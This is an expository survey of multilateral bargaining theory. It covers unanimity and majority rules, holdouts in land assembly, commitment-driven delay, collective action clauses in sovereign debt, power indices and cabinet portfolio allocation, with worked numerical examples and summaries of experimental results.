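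Suppose δ = 0.8 and the plan gives everything to C. A proposes first and tries to keep 0.4, offering B and C 0.3 each. Because A has departed from the plan, B is now due the whole surplus. Getting all of it one round later is worth 0.8 to B now, more than the 0.3 on offer, so B refuses. B then proposes to keep everything, and A and C accept. A ends up with nothing, as it would have under the plan.

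No party can gain by behaving differently:

- **The responder who refuses.** Two responders have at most 1 between them, so one of them has an offer of at most half. The whole surplus next round is worth δ, which is at least as much if δ is at least 1/2.
- **The proposer who departs from the plan.** It gets nothing, so it can't do better than under the plan.
- **A responder who refuses a planned share of x.** It gets x one round later, which is worth only δx.
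- **A proposer who must give everything away.** Any other offer would make one of the other two parties due the whole surplus, so the proposer gets nothing either way.

The argument extends to larger groups. With n parties there are n − 1 responders, and at least one of them is offered 1/(n − 1) or less. That party will refuse if δ ≥ 1/(n − 1). The threshold is 0.5 for three parties, 0.25 for five and 0.01 for 101, so with 101 parties any division is possible unless each refusal destroys more than 99% of the surplus. With two parties the threshold is 1, which no discount factor below 1 can reach, consistent with Rubinstein's single answer.

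Under majority rule, the threshold for 101 parties was 0.515 because defeating a proposal takes many parties, who have to share the reward. Under unanimity, one refusal defeats a proposal, so the whole reward can go to one party.

#### Are the threats believable?

Below the threshold, a proposer can offer each of the others more than they could get by refusing and still keep a share. At δ = 0.4, A could offer B and C slightly more than 0.4 each and keep almost 0.2. Neither could do better by refusing, because even the whole surplus next round is worth only 0.4 now. If they reply one after the other, both accept.

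If the responders reply at the same time, even this escape can fail. Carvalho (2013), in *Perfect Equilibria in Replies in Multiplayer Bargaining*, sets out strategies due to Haller that support every division at any discount factor. Each responder refuses every offer except the planned division. If B expects C to refuse, B's vote makes no difference, so B may as well refuse too, and the same holds for C. B and C can therefore both refuse an offer that both would like to accept.

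Carvalho tests both sets of strategies by adding a small chance that any reply is a mistake. Haller's strategies then fail, because B's vote might matter and B would accept a better offer. Herrero's version of Shaked's strategies also fails, because a party due nothing would no longer accept zero. It could wait for its own turn to propose and hope that the others accepted by mistake. But Carvalho then constructs more complicated strategies, which also reward parties that kept to the plan when another party departs from it. These strategies still work when mistakes are possible, and they still allow every division. The multiplicity therefore doesn't depend on the weak incentives in the original example.

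### An uncertain outcome is not a failed negotiation

In each of the equilibria above, the first proposal passes, so none of the surplus is lost. An outsider who knows only the rules and the discount factor can't predict the division, but the parties can because they all expect the same plan. A custom such as equal shares could create that expectation, so a large group with a strong custom might agree as quickly as two people.

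Talks could still break down if the parties expected different plans. For example, A might offer equal thirds while B was waiting for a half. Equilibrium analysis assumes that the parties all expect the same plan, so the size of the set of equilibria does not measure how often real groups fail to agree.

Herings, Meshalkin and Predtetchinski (2017), in *A one-period memory folk theorem for multilateral bargaining games*, prove that if the parties are patient enough, any agreement in the first round can be an equilibrium outcome, and so can perpetual delay. Shaked's threat can sustain the delay. Suppose everyone expects each proposer to demand the whole surplus and the others to refuse. If A makes a serious offer instead, everyone then expects the responder offered the smaller share to get the whole surplus, so that responder refuses. A therefore gains nothing by making the offer.

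### Restricting the strategies

Stationarity rules out these threats, which depend on past offers. Let x be the proposer's share when the parties propose in rotation. The next party in line could refuse and get x one round later, so it accepts δx. The party after that would have to wait two rounds to propose, so it accepts δ²x, and so on. The shares add up to 1, which gives

x = (1 − δ)/(1 − δⁿ).

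For three parties and δ = 0.8, the shares are 0.410, 0.328 and 0.262. With five parties the first proposer gets 0.297. As δ approaches 1, everyone's share approaches 1/n.

Real negotiators would have to treat a fifth insulting offer exactly like the first, but the retaliation that Baranski and Morton found in majority-rule experiments suggests that many people don't.

The single answer also depends on the parties' positions in the bargaining. *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* (Kultti and Vartiainen, 2009) shows that a stationary equilibrium exists for a wide range of possible payoffs. If small amounts can be moved smoothly among all the parties, the equilibrium outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, as delay becomes negligible. When the parties simply divide money, this solution gives them equal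 shares.

In their counterexample, A and B divide a dollar while C has a separate payoff that takes nothing from either of them. C still gets a turn to propose after B, so A must wait through that turn after refusing B's offer, while B can propose immediately after refusing A's. A's share approaches 1/3 and B's approaches 2/3, although without C they would split the dollar almost equally. This exact case has other stationary equilibria, but Kultti and Vartiainen note that a slight change in the possible payoffs leaves only one, close to this division. Adding a party can therefore change the split between the others even if its payoff takes nothing from theirs.

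#### A preference for simplicity

Stationarity is easier to accept if it follows from a more basic assumption. According to Kultti and Vartiainen, *Multiperson bargaining and strategic complexity* (Chatterjee and Sabourian, 2000) shows that it follows when parties are averse to complexity. In Shaked's example, the first proposal passes, so the parties never carry out their punishments. A party that cares even slightly about simplicity would prefer to drop the punishments from its strategy, but without them proposers have no reason to keep to an arbitrary plan.

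The difficulty is that this preference has to be very strong. Negotiators must prefer to forget even the previous offer when remembering it has no other disadvantage, because the strategies that Herings and colleagues construct look back only one round and still support every agreement. A short memory or a dislike of elaborate plans is therefore not enough. Such a strong preference may suit a simple automated bidder, but a diplomat whose job includes reporting each offer to a government will remember the last one anyway.

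### Changing the procedure

Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, let strategies depend on history, but they also let a party that accepts its share take it and leave while the others continue to bargain over what remains. This gives a single equilibrium.

Shaked's reward for refusing requires everyone else to stay at the table, so that their shares can go to the party that refused. Suppose instead that C accepts x and leaves. If B refuses, only A and B remain, with 1 − x to divide. B proposes next and gets (1 − x)/(1 + δ) in Rubinstein's game, so A must offer B that amount times δ now. The same reasoning applies to C, so both responders get an x that satisfies

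x = δ(1 − x)/(1 + δ), or x = δ/(1 + 2δ).

For any number of parties, the shares are the same as those Ray derived for bargaining in which the first party to refuse proposes next. Ray's derivation assumed stationary play, which isn't needed here.

The procedure suits heirs dividing money already in a bank account, but not parties whose surplus exists only after they all agree, such as a developer assembling land from several owners or a firm negotiating with several unions. Krishna and Serrano had said that their analysis also covers this second case, but Maurya's *A Comment on "Multilateral Bargaining"* shows that it does not.

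Letting parties leave with their shares gives a unique outcome only if they can also see what the others are offered. In Baliga and Serrano's (2001) *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, parties can leave but each responder sees only its own offer, and there are again several equilibrium outcomes. The paper applies the model to negotiations under joint and several liability, where each defendant may have to pay the whole of a claim and private settlements are common.

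Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, study a related procedure in which n parties hold n − 1 two-party sessions. After each session, one party leaves with an agreed share and the other meets someone new. The equilibrium is again unique and approaches the Nash solution. But somebody has to impose the sequence of meetings, and the parties have to honour each partial agreement.

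#### One share at a time

Parties can also settle the shares one by one while still requiring everyone's consent. *Sequential Share Bargaining* finds that this procedure gives each party a unique equilibrium payoff at every discount factor, with immediate agreement.

When only the first share is open, the parties are negotiating over a single number. Its recipient wants it to be high, and everyone else wants it to be low because they will divide the rest. Once all but two shares are fixed, the last two parties face a two-party negotiation with one answer. Working backwards from that answer determines what is at stake at each earlier stage, so the parties cannot promise the whole surplus to someone who rejects an offer.

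This works only if the parties can't reopen a share once it is settled. Many treaty talks instead follow the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so a party can reopen an early concession when it sees a later one. The model also restricts the order in which the parties reply to proposals, which few real negotiations fix in advance.

#### One proposal each

Kim's rule that nobody may propose twice also produces a unique equilibrium under unanimity, because the talks can last at most n rounds. As under majority rule, the other parties expect 1/(n − 1) each if the first proposal fails. The first proposer now needs all of their votes, so it gives them δ in total and keeps 1 − δ, again regardless of the size of the group. When δ is above (n − 1)/n, the first proposer gets less than each of the other parties.

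The table compares the predictions for three parties.

| Procedure | First proposer, δ = 0.8 | The other two, δ = 0.8 | Shares as δ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating proposers, stationary play | 0.410 | 0.328 and 0.262 | 1/3 each |
| Parties that accept may leave | 0.385 | 0.308 each | 1/3 each |
| One proposal per party | 0.200 | 0.400 each | 0, 1/2 and 1/2 |

A unique prediction is useful only to someone who knows which procedure the parties are following. Proposing first helps in two of these cases and is a serious handicap in the third.

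### When it matters who refused

Suppose a refusal affects who proposes next. Let p be the chance that a given party proposes after its own refusal, and let v be the least it will accept. In a stationary equilibrium, a party gets G more as proposer than as responder, where G is what remains after every party, including the proposer, receives its minimum. So v = δ(v + pG), and v is proportional to p. If A always proposes after its own refusal, while B and C each propose after theirs half the time, the shares approach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 as δ approaches 1.

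Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2014), in *On the convergence to the Nash bargaining solution for action-dependent bargaining protocols*, study this case, in which the chance of proposing next depends on who refused. They prove that stationary equilibria exist and are efficient. In a working version, Britz and colleagues (2013) show that the proposals approach a weighted Nash solution, with these chances as the weights, if at least one party has some chance of proposing after its own refusal.

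The result no longer holds if the effect of a refusal also depends on the current state of the talks, such as who made the offer. For example, a committee might let any member who rejects the chair's draft take over the drafting, but not members who reject later drafts. Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski find in *Delay, multiplicity, and non-existence of equilibrium in unanimity bargaining games* that under such rules a stationary equilibrium in pure strategies (one without randomization) may not exist. If one does exist, agreement may be delayed, and more than one outcome may be possible when the parties are patient.

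The committee example shows how delay can arise. A is the chair, B replies before C, and δ = 0.8. Whoever refuses A's offer becomes the permanent proposer. In a stationary equilibrium, a permanent proposer takes everything, because refusing only brings the same offer later. B and C would therefore each need 0.8 to accept A's offer, or 1.6 in total. The surplus is only 1, so B refuses and takes everything one round later, by which time a fifth of the surplus is lost. With n parties, the others together need more than the whole surplus if δ is above 1/(n − 1), the same threshold as in Shaked's example. Above it, the first round always fails in the committee, because anyone who refuses A's offer becomes the permanent proposer. In Shaked's example, a refuser would get everything only if the offer departed from the plan, so a planned offer was safe.

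The stationary equilibrium no longer exists if the rules change so that, when C refuses A's offer, C becomes the permanent proposer with 20% probability and A proposes again otherwise.

- **If everyone expects A's offers to fail,** B will refuse and take everything, so C gains nothing from another offer by A. C accepts 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A can pay B 0.8 and C 0.16 and keep 0.04, so its offer passes.
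- **If everyone expects A's offers to pass,** C can look forward to receiving its price, c, whenever A proposes again. Then c = 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.8c), or 0.444. A would have to pay 1.244, so its offer fails.

Each expectation leads to behaviour that contradicts it, but there are still equilibria without randomization if behaviour can depend on the round. *Multi-lateral strategic bargaining without stationarity* proves that a subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies exists for a general class of bargaining procedures. In the committee, everyone could expect A's offers to pass in odd rounds and fail in even ones. C accepts 0.16 in round one because it expects nothing from an offer by A in round two. In round two C would want 0.262, since A's next offer would give it 0.16, and A can't give C that much on top of B's 0.8. The opposite pattern, with failure in odd rounds, is also an equilibrium.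 The same rules and preferences lead to immediate agreement or to a lost round, depending only on which pattern the parties expect.

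## Holdouts and delay when everyone must agree

In the committee example, a party refused because refusing gave it control of all later proposals. A party may also refuse because its position will be stronger once the others have settled. The usual example of such a holdout is a landowner whose plot a developer needs to complete a project.

### The advantage of selling last

Miceli and Segerson (2011), in *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, study a buyer who negotiates with one owner at a time. Everyone knows what the land and the project are worth, every sale is final, and each negotiation splits the gain from a deal equally. Suppose there are three plots, each worth $1 million to its owner and nothing to the buyer without the other two. The finished project is worth $15 million. The prices follow by working backwards:

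1. When the buyer reaches the third owner, the money for the other two plots is already gone. The last plot turns two useless ones into a $15 million project and costs its owner $1 million, so the deal gains $14 million. Splitting that equally gives a price of $8 million.
2. When the buyer meets the second owner, it expects to pay $8 million for the last plot, so finishing the project is worth only $7 million to it. The gain is $6 million and the price is $4 million.
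3. By the same reasoning, the first owner faces a buyer who expects to be left with $3 million, and gets $2 million.

The project creates $12 million more than the land was worth to its owners. The last owner gets $7 million of this, and the buyer gets $1 million.

If the project were worth less than $7 million, the buyer would expect a loss and wouldn't start, even though the three plots are worth only $3 million to their owners. With n such plots, the project must be worth at least 2ⁿ − 1 times as much as a single plot, which is 31 times for five plots and 1,023 times for ten.

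The buyer does better if a single plot is worth as much to it as to the owner. It then goes ahead with every worthwhile project, but the last owner still takes half of the gain, the one before takes a quarter, and so on. With n owners, the buyer keeps 1/2ⁿ of the gain.

Miceli and Segerson show that the buyer can avoid the problem by keeping the right to cancel earlier purchases, or by buying options, which let it buy each plot later at an agreed price. The buyer then loses nothing if talks with the last owner fail. In the example, each owner gets $4 million, the buyer keeps $3 million, and any project worth more than the land goes ahead.

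### Waiting for the others to sell

If owners can choose when to negotiate, each may wait for the others. Miceli and Segerson (2006), in *A Bargaining Model of Holdouts and Takings*, study two owners who can sell now or later. Suppose each plot is worth 1 to its owner and nothing on its own to the buyer, and the project is worth 12 now or 11 after a delay. Their formulas give these prices:

| | Price for owner A | Price for owner B |
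|---|---|---|
| Both sell now | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| A sells now, B waits | 3 | 6 |
| Both wait | 4 | 4 |

Each owner does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and the delay costs 1. But the middle row is doubtful, because A gets 3 and the buyer 2 if A sells alone, while A would get 4 and the buyer 3 if they waited for B. If A and the buyer could decline to deal without B, B would get only 4 by holding out and would prefer to sell now for 4.33.

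Menezes and Pitchford (2004) also let two sellers choose when to negotiate. According to Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's *Multi-person Bargaining With Complementarity* (2008), holding out causes delay in this model, but the cost of delay disappears as the parties become very patient.

The loss doesn't disappear in *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete Information* (Cai 2000), where the buyer can meet only one seller at a time and pays cash as soon as they agree. A two-seller example shows how this can cause delay even though nobody has private information. Suppose the project is worth 1, the plots are otherwise worthless, and everyone is very patient. The second seller to agree gets about half. The first splits the other half with the buyer, so each gets about a quarter.

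Now suppose the buyer visits the sellers in turn, and everyone expects A to sell first. If the buyer starts with B, B refuses because it can get half by waiting for A to sell, and the round is wasted. A accepts a quarter because, if it refused, B would also refuse and the buyer would return to A. Cai finds that the delay can grow quickly with the number of parties, and that large groups may never agree.

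Contracts that pay sellers only if the project goes ahead don't always prevent wasteful delay. Cai (2003), in *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining*, allows such contracts and lets the buyer move back and forth between sellers. Some equilibria still involve wasteful delay, and the longest possible delay grows with the square of the number of players.

Owners have less power if the buyer can do without some of them. In Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model, the buyer negotiates with all the owners at once and can choose to build a smaller project. Suppose the full project is worth 1 and the parties are very patient. If the project is worth more than half with one plot missing, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer gets everything immediately. If it is worth less than half with one plot missing and nothing with two missing, the buyer's share falls to zero in every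 equilibrium. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar pattern in negotiations among countries, where only indispensable countries have bargaining power and competition drives the price of the others' consent towards zero as the countries become patient.

### When waiting is worthwhile

Some delay is efficient because the surplus is growing. Suppose three parties can divide 1 now or 1.5 in the next round, which is the last, and the discount factor is δ = 0.8. Waiting is worth 1.2 in total, which is more than the 1 available now. Each party expects 0.5 from the last round, which is worth 0.4 now.

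Under unanimity, a proposer would have to give the others 0.8 to reach agreement now and would keep only 0.2, so it waits. Under majority rule, it can give one party 0.4 and keep 0.6. The proposal passes now, and the parties together get 0.2 less than if they had waited.

Merlo and Wilson showed that delay can be efficient when the surplus being divided changes at random. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) reviews the later work. Eraslan and Merlo proved that unanimity is always efficient when the surplus changes this way but majority rule may not be, and Agranov and colleagues found experimental support for the theory. A failed vote is therefore evidence of waste only if agreement at that point would have been worth more than agreement later.

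### Committing to a minimum share

In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, the surplus only shrinks with time, so all delay is wasteful. They add one step to the Baron–Ferejohn model. At the start of each round, each party can publicly commit to reject anything below a minimum share. A government might do this by rallying voters behind a demand, so that backing down would do it serious political damage. Each commitment binds with probability ρ and otherwise lapses, for example because new evidence gives the government an excuse to retreat. A commitment lasts one round and doesn't bind a party that is randomly chosen to propose.

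With three parties under unanimity, δ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, there is one equilibrium in which everyone demands half. Each party expects 0.3125 at the start of a round, so waiting for the next round is worth 0.8 × 0.3125 = 0.25.

- If both responders' commitments bind, they require the whole surplus between them and the proposal fails. This happens a quarter of the time.
- If only one binds, that responder gets 0.5 and the other two parties get 0.25 each.
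- If neither binds, the proposer gets 0.5 and the responders get 0.25 each.

A party could make agreement possible in the first case by lowering its demand to 0.25, but it can get that much by waiting. No party gains by demanding less, and the group loses 6.25% of the surplus on average. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that an inefficient equilibrium of this kind exists for any number of parties.

This example also has an efficient equilibrium, in which everyone demands 0.367. Even if both responders' commitments bind, the proposer keeps 0.267, as much as it would get by waiting. A party that demands another 0.1 gains 0.1 if the other responder's commitment lapses, because the proposer then has more to give, but loses 0.1 if that commitment binds and the proposal fails. The equilibrium therefore exists only if commitments bind at least half the time.

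In a larger group, there are more commitments that might lapse, so asking for more is more tempting. It pays whenever the chance that at least one of the other n − 2 responders' commitments lapses is above one half. An efficient equilibrium therefore requires

ρⁿ⁻² ≥ 1/2.

If commitments bind 90% of the time, only groups of eight or fewer can avoid delay. In larger groups, the delay grows quickly with size. In the fastest symmetric equilibrium, agreement takes an average of 1.8 rounds with nine parties, 4.4 with ten and about 54 with twelve.

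Under any quota short of unanimity, even all but one, every stationary equilibrium is efficient. A proposer can leave out a party that demands too much, so the parties undercut one another until nobody demands more than its continuation value. The shares are the same as in the original Baron–Ferejohn model.

Meeting more often may also help under unanimity. If the time between rounds is very short, commitments rarely lapse within a round, and an efficient equilibrium exists for any group size. Inefficient equilibria remain, but waiting for a single lapse causes little loss. This result assumes that parties can renew their commitments just as quickly, which seems unrealistic for a government that has to rally its voters each time.

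### When nobody knows what agreement is worth to the others

In all of these models, the parties know one another's payoffs. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) consider a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's consent, where each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them. If these values are independent, under very mild conditions the probability that the group makes an efficient yes decision goes to zero as the group grows. This can happen even if everyone knows that yes is efficient.

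Suppose 100 people are considering a project that costs $100. Each values it at either $3 or nothing, with equal probability, so its expected total value is $150. Those who value it at nothing would veto any plan that charged them. Someone who values it at $3 could avoid paying by claiming to value it at nothing, and would lose from the lie only if it stopped the project.

The efficient rule is to go ahead if at least 34 people report a value of $3. One person's report matters only if exactly 33 of the other 99 report $3, which happens about 0.03% of the time. That person will therefore pay at most 0.03% of $3 on average, and the whole group will contribute only about five cents. If the rule requires 50 such reports, each report matters about 8% of the time, and the group contributes about $12 on average. But the project still goes ahead 54% of the time, so its average cost is $54. To cover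 the cost, the group would have to reject most worthwhile projects.

The result holds for any procedure, because every procedure has to give people a reason to reveal what agreement is worth to them. But it depends on how fast the cost grows with the number of people, n. Mailath and Postlewaite assume that the cost grows in proportion to n, as it would if a developer had to compensate every owner. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) shows that the most a group can collect grows with √n. If the cost grows more slowly than that, the chance of going ahead can approach 100%, so a large group may find it easier than a small one to pay for something with a fixed cost.

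Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, extend the negative result to cases where people know something about their neighbours' values. They assume the rules treat everyone alike. If an organizer knew exactly how each person's beliefs related to their values, they could design bets that would make people tell the truth, but Lehrer and Neeman doubt anyone could do this in a large group.

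In the oil industry, several owners often drill into the same field, and they would generally recover more if they ran it as a single unit. Despite general agreement that this was efficient, up to 80% of Texas fields and up to 60% of Oklahoma fields still weren't fully run as single units in 1975. These figures are consistent with the theory, but they don't show whether the cause was private information or ordinary holding out.

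### Why counting votes is misleading

A simpler explanation is that large groups fail because more people have to say yes. If each responder independently accepts with probability 0.9, a proposal that needs unanimity passes 81% of the time with three parties (0.9²) and 53% of the time with seven (0.9⁶). This assumes that offers and votes don't change with group size, but they may. It also doesn't explain why larger groups would do worse under majority rule. With the same 0.9, a proposal that needs only a majority would pass at least 99% of the time in either group, and slightly more often in the larger one.

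In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) tested the effect of group size with 101 students at Oxford. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50, and each failed proposal halved the money. Every student made a proposal and voted on all the others before the computer picked which proposal would count. The table covers the first round of bargaining in all 15 games.

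| | Majority, 3 people | Majority, 7 people | Unanimity, 3 people | Unanimity, 7 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals that passed | 88% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| Yes votes by people other than the proposer | 67% | 59% | 84% | 91% |
| Proposer's average demand, as a multiple of an equal share | 1.21 | 1.75 | 1.07 | 1.28 |
| Yes votes on positive offers below an equal share | 54% | 51% | 57% | 75% |

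Larger groups more often failed to agree under both rules. Miller and Vanberg give three reasons for the failures in large groups and under unanimity: more people had to agree, many rejected offers below an equal share, and proposers in larger groups asked for more relative to an equal share.

Contrary to expectations, the experiment found no general tendency for individual voters to be tougher in large groups or under unanimity. Under unanimity, people were more willing to accept low offers in groups of seven than in groups of three, which partly offset the greater number of votes needed. If individual acceptance had stayed at 84% and votes had been independent, only 35% of proposals would have passed in groups of seven.

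In the experiment, moving from majority rule to unanimity lowered the passage rate by 14 percentage points in groups of three and by 8 points in groups of seven. This doesn't support the argument the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that the extra cost of unanimity would be greater in larger groups.

Miller and Vanberg's earlier *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* found more signs of toughness under unanimity. In their experiment, 48 students bargained in groups of three, and each failure to agree cost only 10% of the money. First-round proposals passed 87% of the time under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. When an offer was about equal to a student's continuation value, 48% rejected it under majority rule and 64% under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing is riskier under majority rule because the next proposer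 may leave the refuser out.

### Collective action clauses

Some government bond contracts have replaced unanimity with a smaller quota. If a government can't repay its debt, its creditors may all gain by accepting lower payments, but each would rather be paid in full while the others accept less. Bonds issued under New York law traditionally required each holder's consent to any change in the payment terms. A collective action clause lets a supermajority, often 75%, change those terms for everyone.

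Argentina has restructured its debt both with and without collective action clauses. After it defaulted in 2001, holders of about 93% of the debt accepted new bonds in exchanges in 2005 and 2010. Some of the others sued, and in 2016 Argentina paid them far more than the earlier participants had received. In 2020 Argentina restructured bonds that had the clauses. Holders of about 93% again accepted, and the clauses extended the deal to about 99% of the debt. The clauses explain why so few creditors could stay out in 2020, but they may not explain how many accepted, because the terms and circumstances also differed.

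The way votes are pooled also matters. In 2012 Greece passed a law that pooled the votes of everyone holding bonds issued under Greek law. Holders of about 86% of these bonds accepted a restructuring, which then bound the rest. Greece's foreign-law bonds mostly required a separate vote for each series, and holdouts blocked the deal in about half of those series. Greece later paid the holdouts in full.

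A veto is much cheaper to acquire when bondholders vote separately in each series. If a country has 20 series of bonds worth $1 billion each and the quota is 75%, a fund needs just over $250 million of bonds to block the deal in one series, but just over $5 billion to block a pooled vote.

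## Unequal votes: power indices, proposal rights and cabinet posts

Bondholders usually have votes in proportion to their holdings, and parties in a parliament have votes in proportion to their seats. More votes don't always bring more bargaining strength. If three parties hold 45, 45 and 9 seats, any two of them have a majority, so the party with 9 seats is as useful a partner as either of the others.

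Suppose instead that one party has three votes, four small parties have one each, and a proposal needs four of the seven votes. The large party can win with any one small party. The small parties can win without it only if all four agree.

### Counting decisive votes

A power index measures how often each party's votes decide the result. The Shapley–Shubik index applies the Shapley value to voting. It is the fraction of possible orders of arrival in which a party turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. The large party does this if it arrives second, third or fourth. If it arrives first, its three votes are not enough to win, and if it arrives last, the small parties have already won. Its index is therefore 3/5, and each small party's is 1/10.

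The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions in which a party is decisive, regardless of the order in which parties join. The large party is decisive when it joins one, two or three small parties, which can happen in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 ways. A small party is decisive in only two cases, when it joins either the large party alone or the other three small parties. The total is 14 + 4 × 2 = 22, so the large party's index is 14/22, or 7/11, and each small party's is 1/11.

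Both indices give the large party well over its 3/7 of the votes.

### What the votes cost

Now let the parties divide a surplus of 1 under the Baron–Ferejohn closed rule, with δ close to 1 and each party's chance of proposing equal to its share of the votes. Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2005), in *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining*, show that in the stationary equilibrium the large party expects 3/7 and each small party 1/7:

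1. The large party's support costs about its expected payoff of 3/7, and a small party's costs about 1/7.
2. When the large party proposes, it buys one small party's vote and keeps 6/7.
3. When a small party proposes, it needs three more votes. It can get them from the large party or from the other three small parties. Either way it pays 3/7 and keeps 4/7.
4. If small proposers choose the large party a quarter of the time, the large party expects (3/7)(6/7) + (4/7)(1/4)(3/7) = 3/7. The small parties expect the remaining 4/7 between them, or 1/7 each.

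The large party can't demand more for its support than three small parties together. If it did, small parties would leave it out of their proposals, and it would get something only when it proposed. Its expected payoff would then fall to 0.36, and it would have to demand less.

Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2005), in *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting*, generalize this argument. Three votes from one party are a perfect substitute for one vote from each of three parties, so competition should give them the same total payoff. Expected payoffs are then proportional to voting weights. In a working version, Snyder and colleagues (2001) prove the result for an idealized legislature with a continuum of members and calculate the payoffs case by case for small legislatures.

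The gap between this result and the indices grows with the number of parties. The table covers cases with increasing numbers of small parties, where the large party is always one vote short of a majority.

| Parties | Large party's votes | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf index | Expected payoff with random proposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 of 7 | 0.600 | 0.636 | 0.429 |
| 6 | 4 of 9 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.444 |
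| 101 | 99 of 199 | 0.980 | almost 1 | 0.497 |

With 100 small parties, the large party decides nearly every randomly formed coalition. But it has to compete with 99 small votes, which together can be won for about half of the surplus.

#### The nucleolus

The payoffs of 3/7 and 1/7 also match the nucleolus, another solution from cooperative game theory. A coalition's excess is what it could secure on its own minus what its members get. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Unlike the core, it gives an answer when people divide a dollar by majority rule.

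In the example, any winning coalition can secure 1. If the large party gets 3/7 and the others get 1/7 each, the large party and one small party together have 4/7, as do the four small parties. Each of these coalitions therefore has an excess of 1 − 4/7 = 3/7. Giving the large party more would raise the excess of the four small parties, and giving it less would raise the excess of at least one pair made up of the large party and a small party. If the parties instead got their Shapley–Shubik indices, the four small parties would together have only 0.4 and an excess of 0.6.

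As Fréchette and colleagues note, Maria Montero showed in 2001 that random-proposer bargaining leads to the nucleolus if each party's chance of proposing is proportional to its bargaining power. Montero (2006) describes the nucleolus as self-confirming because, if it sets the parties' chances of proposing, it is also an equilibrium set of expected payoffs. The Shapley–Shubik index does not have this property. If the large party proposed 60% of the time, it would expect only about 53% of the surplus.

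### The power to propose

The large party's payoff doesn't depend on proposing exactly 3/7 of the time. The next table gives its expected payoff at δ = 0.8 when the small parties share the remaining chance of proposing equally.

| Large party's chance of proposing | 0% | 5% | 10% | 16–48% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its expected payoff | 0% | 17% | 31% | 43% | 76% | 100% |

In the middle range, the choice of partners offsets differences in the chance of proposing, as it did with equal votes. If all five parties are equally likely to propose, small proposers choose the large party 92% of the time instead of 25%. Outside this range, small proposers already choose the large party always or never, so they can't adjust further.

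Kalandrakis (2006), in *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, proves more generally that under any voting rule, and however patient the parties are, any division of the surplus can be the parties' expected payoffs, given suitable probabilities of proposing. A party's votes alone therefore put no limits on its expected payoff.

The right to propose can even give a share to a party whose vote never matters. In the original European Economic Community, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Every other country had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result, and its power was zero on both indices. Snyder and colleagues calculate that Luxembourg would expect 4.8% of the surplus if all six countries were equally likely to propose. In practice, the European Commission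 made the proposals, so the 4.8% is hypothetical.

When three countries joined the European Economic Community in 1973, Luxembourg's share of the votes fell from 1 in 17 to 2 in 58. But its Banzhaf index rose from 0 to 0.016, because its votes became decisive in a few coalitions. In the bargaining model, by contrast, Luxembourg's payoff fell to 3.5%. In an experiment described in *Legislative Bargaining Experiments*, Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton added a member to a committee without changing the budget or the voting rule. The effect on the original members depended on whether they had previously held a veto.

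### What an index can measure

Defenders of power indices point out that people often have to choose a voting rule before they know what the members will decide, who will make proposals, or which members will agree. An index can be calculated from the voting rule alone. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish power as influence over a decision from power as an expected share of a prize, and the Banzhaf index measures influence.

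Suppose each of the five parties is equally likely to support or oppose a bill, independently of the others. The large party's vote then decides the result in 14 of the 16 ways the other four parties can vote, and a small party's vote does so in 2 of 16. The large party therefore has seven times as much influence as a small one, with only three times as many votes.

Snyder and colleagues object that the indices treat all orders or coalitions as equally likely, however expensive they are. This seems a good reason not to use the indices to predict how parties will divide money. The objection is weaker when members vote on a yes-or-no question and can't pay each other, though even then their opinions are rarely independent.

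### Dividing a cabinet

Coalition governments offer a test of these theories, because the parties have to divide the cabinet posts. Usually one party, the formateur, takes the lead in putting the coalition together. According to Gamson's law, named after the sociologist William Gamson, each party in the government gets a share of the posts equal to its share of the government's seats. If two parties with 40 and 20 seats form a government with 15 ministries, they should get 10 and 5.

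Parties in coalition governments tend to receive cabinet posts roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute. Browne and Franklin (1973) compared parties' shares of posts and seats in the postwar coalitions of 13 European democracies and found a slope of 1.07, where exact proportionality would give 1. Warwick and Druckman (2001) studied 12 countries from 1946 to 1989. Counting all posts equally, they found that for each percentage point of the government's seats a party contributed, partners got 1.05 percentage points of the posts and formateurs got 0.87. Warwick and Druckman (2006) accounted for experts' ratings of each post's importance and again found a strong proportional relationship.

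These results fit poorly with the Baron–Ferejohn model, in which the formateur should get much more than its partners. Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2005), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, argue that earlier researchers measured bargaining strength incorrectly. In the model, a party's strength depends on which coalitions it can turn into winners, and seat counts can misrepresent this. If four parties have 6, 5, 5 and 1 seats, any two of the first three have a majority and the fourth is never needed. The parties' voting weights are the smallest whole numbers that describe this situation, which are 1, 1, 1 and 0.

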